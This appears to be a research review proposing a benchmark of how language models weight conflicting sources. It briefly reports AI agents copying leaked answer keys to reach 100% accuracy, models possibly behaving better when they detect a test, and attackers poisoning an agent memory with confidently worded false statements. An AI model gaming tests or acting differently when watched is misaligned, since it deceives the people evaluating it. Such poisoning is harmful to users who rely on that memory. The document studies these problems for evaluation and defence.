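A model can tell 500 from 501 about as easily as 500 from 900, so no conflict between two typed numbers is too small to notice. If a prompt presents both numbers as exact measurements of the same thing, even a difference of 1 shows that something is wrong. The model could reasonably suspect a misprint, a second object or a deliberate trick.

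Doubt about whether two cues concern the same object can distort a measured weight without being obvious in the answers. Suppose an observer considers cues A and B equally reliable, but thinks there is only a 40% chance that they concern the same object. When asked about B's object, it would give A a weight of 0.5 if the cues concern the same object and 0 if they don't. Its overall weight on A is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for B. A researcher who assumed that both cues concern the same object would conclude that the observer considers B four times as reliable as A.

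Varying the size of the conflict helps separate these explanations, because a larger conflict should increase the doubt but not change the cues' reliability. Researchers can also measure the doubt directly. *Image statistics determine the integration of visual cues to motion-in-depth* reports an experiment in which people saw one moving object with consistent cues and one with conflicting cues, and said which object had changed in physical size. Researchers could likewise ask a language model whether a picture and a sentence agree.

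A bias in reading one cue can also enlarge or hide the conflict the researcher intended. Negen and colleagues found that such biases may stop people from combining cues at all. Adults trained to reduce the bias between what they saw and heard combined the two more afterward. A model could likewise fail to combine cues because one is biased relative to the other.

One remedy is to make disagreement between cues normal. Jones describes a method in which the experimenter adds independent random noise to each cue on every trial, then measures how strongly the answers follow each one. The cues agree on average, which may discourage observers from deciding that one is faulty. For typed readings, the prompt can explain the noise. If two instruments have standard deviations of 1 and 2 centimetres, their readings will differ by 3 centimetres or more 18% of the time, so a gap of that size is no reason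 to suspect either instrument. The remedy works only if the model believes the explanation, which brings back the problem of stated reliability.

### Recognising the exercise

A prompt that gives two estimates and their standard deviations resembles an exercise in a statistics textbook. A model that recognises the exercise can calculate the answer with the formula for a weighted average. The measured weight will then be ideal, but it may be weak evidence of how the same model would treat two conflicting delivery estimates in a long email thread.

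Nguyen and colleagues found a difference between a standard error and a plus-or-minus sign, which gives some reason for concern, although the sign's ambiguity may explain part of the difference. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, telling models to combine the sources didn't generally help, but most of those models had no room to write out a formula.

Recognising when a formula applies and using it correctly is still a real ability. Experiments on people have a similar limitation. Rahnev and Denison observe that studies that found ideal combination generally used trained observers who completed many trials with cues that nearly agreed. Those studies' results don't guarantee that people weight evidence equally well in unfamiliar situations.

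A researcher could test how far the ability extends by presenting the same evidence in two prompts. One would ask for the best estimate of a journey time from two forecasts with known errors. The other would mention the forecasts in passing and ask when a driver should leave to arrive on time on average. The ideal weights are the same in both. If a model gave the better forecast a weight of 0.9 in the first prompt and 0.5 in the second, it could do the calculation but did not apply it when the prompt didn't ask for an estimate. Repeating the second prompt with only one forecast at a time would check that each forecast affects the model's answer.

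A model can detect that it is being tested even when the prompt disguises the formula. If it then weighs evidence more carefully, its measured weights could be closer to the ideal observer's than its weights in ordinary use. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare its test answers with its answers to similar conflicts in real work.

### From answers to computation

Different computations can produce the same answers. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, a shift in the hinted answer's log-odds alone accounted for 95 to 99% of the change that hints caused. Bayes' rule predicts a change of this form, but so does training that rewards a model for following hints. A reward of 1 with a penalty strength of 0.25 adds 4 to the hinted answer's log-odds, almost exactly what Bayes' rule adds for a source that is right 95% of the time. A model could therefore learn to respond this way without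 representing the source's accuracy.

The equations that researchers fit also contain assumptions about how the evidence arises. Barua and colleagues borrow theirs from studies of perception, which treat cues as measurements of the same quantity with independent noise. This suits two instruments measuring a rod better than a photograph and a passage written to contradict it. The equation may still predict a model's preferences well, but that doesn't mean the model represents the two sources as independent measurements.

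Evidence from inside a model can help explain its errors. A model that labels a purple banana yellow may have misread the colour, or registered it correctly and then overridden it with its prior expectations. Xie and Alanwar cite research that supports the second explanation. The models in that research encoded the image correctly but lost the information when they had to choose between the image and their prior, and a few components in the later stages of processing caused the override. Better image quality would not necessarily fix such an error.

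Perception researchers also measure more than people's answers. In *Testing models of sensory cue integration with physiological measurements*, Scarfe, Horwood and Riddell (2026) infer cue weights from how people's eyes turn and focus as a target's distance changes. They could predict the eyes' responses to several cues together from the responses to each cue alone, though this was clearer for turning than for focusing. They see these measurements as a complement to people's judgements, since cues could have different weights at different stages of processing.

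A measured weight may be enough to predict a model's answers under familiar conditions, whatever computation produces it. The computation matters more when conditions change, because two models with the same measured weights could respond differently to a new source or question. Some models may not have a single weight to find, since Li and colleagues got different results when they measured the same belief in two ways.

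## Designing a benchmark of source weighting

A benchmark of source weighting would give a model conflicting evidence from sources of known reliability and compare its answers with those of an ideal observer. Most of the parts exist in separate studies, but no published benchmark appears to combine them.

Ordinary benchmarks may hardly test source weighting. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes a memory for AI agents that stores a probability for each possible fact, such as a person's employer, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Singh replaced these updates with a rule that keeps the latest statement and tested it on part of LoCoMo, a standard set of questions about long conversations. The score barely changed, from 36.8 to 36.3 out of 100, because the conversations rarely contained contradictory statements of differing reliability.

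### The cost of a wrong weight

Even when sources do conflict, accuracy is a blunt test of weighting. Suppose two independent, unbiased instruments have errors with standard deviations a and b, and the ideal weight on B is w*. An observer that uses the weight w instead will miss the ideal estimate by (w − w*) times the difference between the readings. That difference has a variance of a² + b² and is unrelated to the error in the ideal estimate, so the average squared error is

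error = minimum + (w − w*)² × (a² + b²)

The two instruments that measured a rod have standard deviations of 1 and 2. The ideal weight on B is 0.2, which gives the combined estimate its minimum variance of 0.80. Equal weighting adds 0.45 to that variance, while ignoring B adds only 0.20, so a model that uses just one source can be more accurate than one that uses both.

Smaller weighting mistakes are hard to detect from errors alone. A weight of 0.3 instead of 0.2 adds 0.05 to the mean squared error, which makes the typical error 3% larger. Detecting this would take roughly 4,000 trials, even if the model added no noise of its own. Forecasters have a related problem, since a plain average of several forecasts often does as well as a carefully weighted one. One explanation, reported in the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), is that the gain from optimal weights is often too small to make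 up for the errors in estimating them.

When the answer is a choice, models that weight sources differently can have the same accuracy. Suppose a question has two options, and a source that is right 95% of the time contradicts an independent one that is right 80% of the time. The ideal observer chooses the first source's answer with 83% confidence. A model that ignores the second source makes the same choice with 95% confidence, so its accuracy is the same.

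### Scores that detect wrong weights

Comparing each answer with the ideal estimate instead of the true value solves this problem. A model that gives B a weight of 0.3 misses the ideal estimate by about 0.22 centimetres on a typical trial, which is easy to see without the scatter in the true values. If the model's answers also vary randomly by 0.5 centimetres, a regression on the two readings can distinguish a weight of 0.3 from one of 0.2 in about 40 trials.

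The same approach works for probabilities. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses the squared difference between the model's probability and the ideal one, which is the avoidable part of the expected squared error. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the KL divergence, which is the avoidable part of the *log loss*, a penalty that grows steeply when a model is confident and wrong. In the example with two sources, the unavoidable log loss is 0.46 and ignoring the second source adds 0.10.

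Scoring against ideal probabilities also limits one kind of cheating. In Dai and colleagues' test, AI agents that found the recorded answers could reach 100% accuracy by copying them. When the researchers scored these copied answers against the true probabilities, the agents did worse than a predictor that made the best use of the visible information.

The distance between a model's answer and the ideal answer doesn't show what kind of mistake the model makes. Xie and Alanwar's slope, from regressing measured weights on ideal weights, is more informative if the benchmark also reports the average difference between the measured and ideal weights. The table compares five imaginary observers. Source A's errors have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and source B's have a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 centimetres, equally often.

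| Observer | Weights on B | Typical error | Slope | Average difference from ideal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.80, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Adjusts half as much as it should | 0.65, 0.50, 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always gives B 0.2 too little | 0.60, 0.30, 0 | 0.78 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Always weights both equally | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the better source | 1, either 0 or 1, 0 | 0.87 | 1.67 | 0 |

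The observer that adjusts half as much as it should has a typical error only 5% above the minimum, although its slope is far from 1. A slope above 1 is also a mistake. Ma and colleagues' consistency score counts only the direction of each change, so it would not distinguish these cases.

Being able to predict a model's responses on held-out trials doesn't show that the model weights its sources well. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, for example, Qwen's responses to hints were predictable but far from ideal.

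A benchmark could predict the model's held-out answers twice, once with the ideal weights and once with weights fitted to its other answers. If the fitted weights do much better, the model is consistently weighting the sources wrongly. If neither set predicts well, the model has no stable weights to score. No study discussed here reports both predictions.

### Stated and true error rates

If a prompt describes a source as right 80% of the time, the source should be right on 80% of the benchmark's questions. Its stated and true reliability then give the same ideal weight. Several existing tests don't meet this condition. The predictor in Guo and colleagues' test named the same option regardless of its stated accuracy, and the outlets in Learn2Discern were right equally often regardless of their reputation.

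The safest procedure is to draw the true answer first, then generate each report using the error rates in the prompt. Those rates should specify how often each source makes each mistake, because, as Kawada and Kellis show, a source's usual mistakes affect how much weight its report deserves. The sources should also be fictional, like Guan's villagers, so that a model can't rely on their reputations.

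Filtering the questions afterwards can undo the match. Suppose a source is right on 80 of 100 questions, and the designer discards half of those 80 as too easy for models. The source is now right on 40 of the remaining 60, or 67%, and with two options the ideal shift falls from 1.39 to 0.69. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem. Its tasks were selected by length, complexity and difficulty, so its formula for the ideal prediction no longer fits them exactly. Selecting on information in the prompt is safer, because the ideal answer already accounts for it.

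### Crossing reliability with everything else

Each source should appear with every level of reliability, in every position, and against both weak and strong opposing evidence. Otherwise a model could score well by learning that the first source is usually better, or that it should agree with any source rated 75% reliable.

*Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) tests source weighting with prompts whose evidence supports one of two answers with a probability of 60 to 90%. A source then asserts the other answer and states its own accuracy. The model should switch only if that accuracy is higher than the probability of its current answer. If the source is right 75% of the time, the model should switch from an answer with a probability of 70%, but not from one with a probability of 80%.

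Qwen2.5-7B made the right decision 64% of the time, and 84% after Yang and Yeung trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. The training used only decimals, but the trained model still scored 81% with percentages. It scored only 43% with wordings such as "3 of 4 comparable cases". A benchmark should keep some wordings and reliability values out of any published training set, so that a high score doesn't just reflect practice with one format.

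In other items, a source's prestige conflicts with its accuracy. A senior expert whose audited accuracy is 50% should have no influence, while an anonymous commenter with 90% should have a great deal. When such experts disagreed with the trained model, it kept its answer 85% of the time, up from 44% before training. But when an independent audit contradicted a source's claimed accuracy, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, down from 46%. Training had taught it to rely on sources' claims about their own accuracy, so a benchmark needs to include sources that overstate theirs.

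These items record only whether the model switched. A model could switch at the right point and still be far too confident, so a benchmark should ask for probabilities as well.

Some sources should be uninformative, and some should be worse than chance, as in Guo and colleagues' test. A numerical version, which would be new, could attribute a reading to a broken instrument that displays random numbers, so the ideal weight on the reading is zero. Replacing the reading with an irrelevant sentence would show how much the answers move just because the prompt is longer.

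### Reports that share errors

Two sources that are each right 80% of the time give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. That answer is 80% likely to be correct if one source copied the other, and 94% likely if they worked independently. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule can be right in both cases if the observer knows only the reports and the sources' accuracy. The prompt therefore has to reveal how the reports are related, or at least provide clues.

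Shao and colleagues have built items of this type. Each item has a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that produce three reports each. A report is right 65% of the time, but reports from the same source share some errors. The prompt gives all the probabilities, so the ideal answer can be calculated exactly.

The correlation between reports from one source is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. When all three reports agree, they should count as much as 3, 1.70, 1.27 or 1 independent reports, respectively. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports should raise a probability from 50% to 74%. Treating them as independent would raise it to 86%, and counting them as a single report would raise it to only 65%.

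Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right. At a correlation of 0.3, both counted the three reports as 1.70 reports. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.64 and GPT-6 Luna as 0.67, although a fixed pair of weights fit these two models' answers much less well. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna did not, so the difference may come from reasoning as much as from the models.

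The researchers then told the models to count only each source's earliest report. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed this instruction on all 744 problems, and their answers went from nearly perfect to about 21 percentage points from the ideal on a typical problem. Luna followed it on only 165 problems, yet its answers improved. Scoring models by how well they follow a rule of thumb such as "count each source once" would have wrongly ranked Opus and Sol above Luna.

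Models have more trouble allowing for copying when the evidence is in ordinary prose. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) reports that two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, counted repeated news reports as confirmation and ignored a note that the reports shared a source. When the researchers removed the copies, Llama 3.2 accepted fewer false claims, but its acceptance rate for true claims also fell by 10 percentage points. A benchmark with only false claims would not have detected that drop.

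### Large conflicts

Items with large conflicts need to state the probability of an error and its consequences. For example, a prompt could give a 10% chance that instrument B measured a different rod, and specify the lengths of the rods in the workshop. Nguyen and colleagues already test this by pairing a description that has a 50% chance of being wrong with a set of examples. A version with two sources and several sizes of conflict would be new. The natural score is the distance from the ideal answer, since the ideal weight changes with every reading.

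### Numbers and prose

A model that recognises a textbook exercise may weight sources better than it does in ordinary work, so a benchmark should present the same problems both as textbook exercises and as ordinary work. Dai and colleagues have a method for writing realistic text without losing the exact probabilities. A program draws the facts of a case, such as a company's debts and cash flow, and a fixed rule decides the outcome. The model reads a memo containing only some of these facts. The probabilities stay exact as long as the memo includes every fact that the calculation treats as visible and reveals nothing else about the outcome.

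The memos test whether a model can learn from 25 earlier cases how much different facts should count, not whether it can weight sources. The exact probabilities are those of an observer who knows the whole process, which nobody could fully learn from 25 cases, so some of a model's shortfall may be unavoidable.

A memo written to test source weighting would mention two forecasts of a journey time in passing and describe their reliability in words with a definite meaning. A list of the forecaster's last 20 errors nearly determines the ideal weight, while "usually within ten minutes" is too vague to do so. No study discussed here has matched numerical and prose versions of the same source-weighting problems.

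Real evidence would be a useful supplement. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked models to judge biological hypotheses from real findings of varying reliability. Without extra training, the models' probabilities were about as accurate as always giving the base rate. However, researchers can't calculate exactly how much each real finding should count.

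### Number of trials

The table gives a rough budget for one model, assuming that its numerical answers vary at random by half the typical difference between the two readings. With 100 trials, each weight then has a standard error of 0.05. If each source's standard deviation can be 1, 2, 4 or 8, the slope across all 16 pairs has a standard error of about 0.04. For sources that name an answer, 200 questions would give the average shift a standard error of about 0.1 if shifts vary between questions as much as Guo and colleagues found.

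| Part | Conditions | Trials in each | Total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One numerical source alone | 4 reliabilities | 100 | 400 | Exists for an image or a sentence |
| Two independent numerical sources | 16 pairs | 100 | 1,600 | Exists for an image with a sentence |
| A source that names an answer | 5 accuracies and no source | 200 | 1,200 | Exists, but without matching true accuracies |
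| Reports that share errors | 4 correlations | 744 | 2,976 | Exists (Shao and colleagues) |
| Large conflicts | 5 sizes | 100 | 500 | Exists in part (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| The same problems in prose | As above | As above | 6,676 | Proposed |

The benchmark totals about 13,400 queries. Shao and colleagues' experiment used 14,400 per model, which cost $80 for Opus 5.5 and 43 cents for GPT-6 Luna. The benchmark is therefore affordable, although long memos would raise the price.

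The budget depends on asking models to state their probabilities. Estimating each one from 20 sampled answers would take 20 times as many queries for sources that name an answer, and 20 samples would still be too few. With the half-count correction, they can't produce a log-odds estimate above 3.7, but a source that is right 95% of the time should move an answer from 50% to a log-odds of 4.04. Researchers could sample many answers to a few questions to check that stated probabilities match the model's choices.

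### Detecting conflict without weighting it

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how far documents support or contradict the claims in a response, which is easy to confuse with source weighting. A language model splits the response into separate claims and, for each claim, labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. One score is the share of claims that have documents on both sides. The other is the average share of contradicting documents among those that take a side. Lower scores are better. In 93% of 2,293 test cases, the system correctly identified whether documents conflicted.

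Liu and colleagues acknowledge that all documents count equally. Suppose the national statistics office gives one population figure and three forum posts give another. On the second measure, where lower is better, repeating the office's figure scores 0.75 because three of the four documents contradict it, while repeating the forum posts' figure scores 0.25. An ideal observer that trusted the office far more would prefer the office's figure and have little reason to hedge.

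The researchers also returned the detected conflicts to models and let them answer again, which usually improved accuracy on a set of questions about common misconceptions. In one failure, a model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents contradicted it. Asking a model to rate the documents' trustworthiness before answering raised accuracy from 85.03% to 85.19%, or about one more correct answer in 600. This is a weak test of the value of weighting, because the ratings may have been poor and accuracy is insensitive to weights anyway.

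### When confident claims are false

Singh's memory system weights each statement by its reliability, which it estimates from the wording, so "confirmed" counts for more than "I think". Singh tested it on 60 invented scenarios in which people make contradictory statements about a changing fact. Confident statements tend to be true in four of the five types of scenario, but in the fifth the true statement is hesitant and the false one is confident.

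| System | Average of the four ordinary types | Confident claims false |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by confidence | 100% | 0% |
| A language model that reads every statement | 90% | 17% |
| Latest statement | 67% | 42% |
| Most frequent statement | 46% | 50% |

Singh included the fifth type to guard against a rigged test and expected reliability weighting to fail on it. Nothing in these scenarios reveals that confidence has become misleading, so the score of 0% doesn't show bad weighting. Weighting by confidence still has the highest average of the four across all five types, at 80%.

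A fairer item would let the model infer the reversal. The prompt could show that nine of a speaker's ten earlier confident statements were wrong. An ideal observer with a uniform prior over the speaker's accuracy would then estimate it at 17%. With two possible answers, the speaker's next confident statement should lower the log-odds of the speaker's answer by 1.6.

Singh also found that an attacker could exploit the system by writing confidently. The system gave false statements with words like "confirmed" and "verified" an average reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore capped each statement's reliability according to the channel it came through. With web content capped at 0.2, even 50 false statements could not overturn a fact that four trusted statements had established. But when true corrections came through a channel capped at 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

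In both of these tests, the caps differed from the true error rates because everything the attacker wrote was false and every correction was true. If 30% of the statements from the second channel were true, as its cap implies, researchers could calculate the ideal observer's accuracy and see how much of the loss was avoidable.
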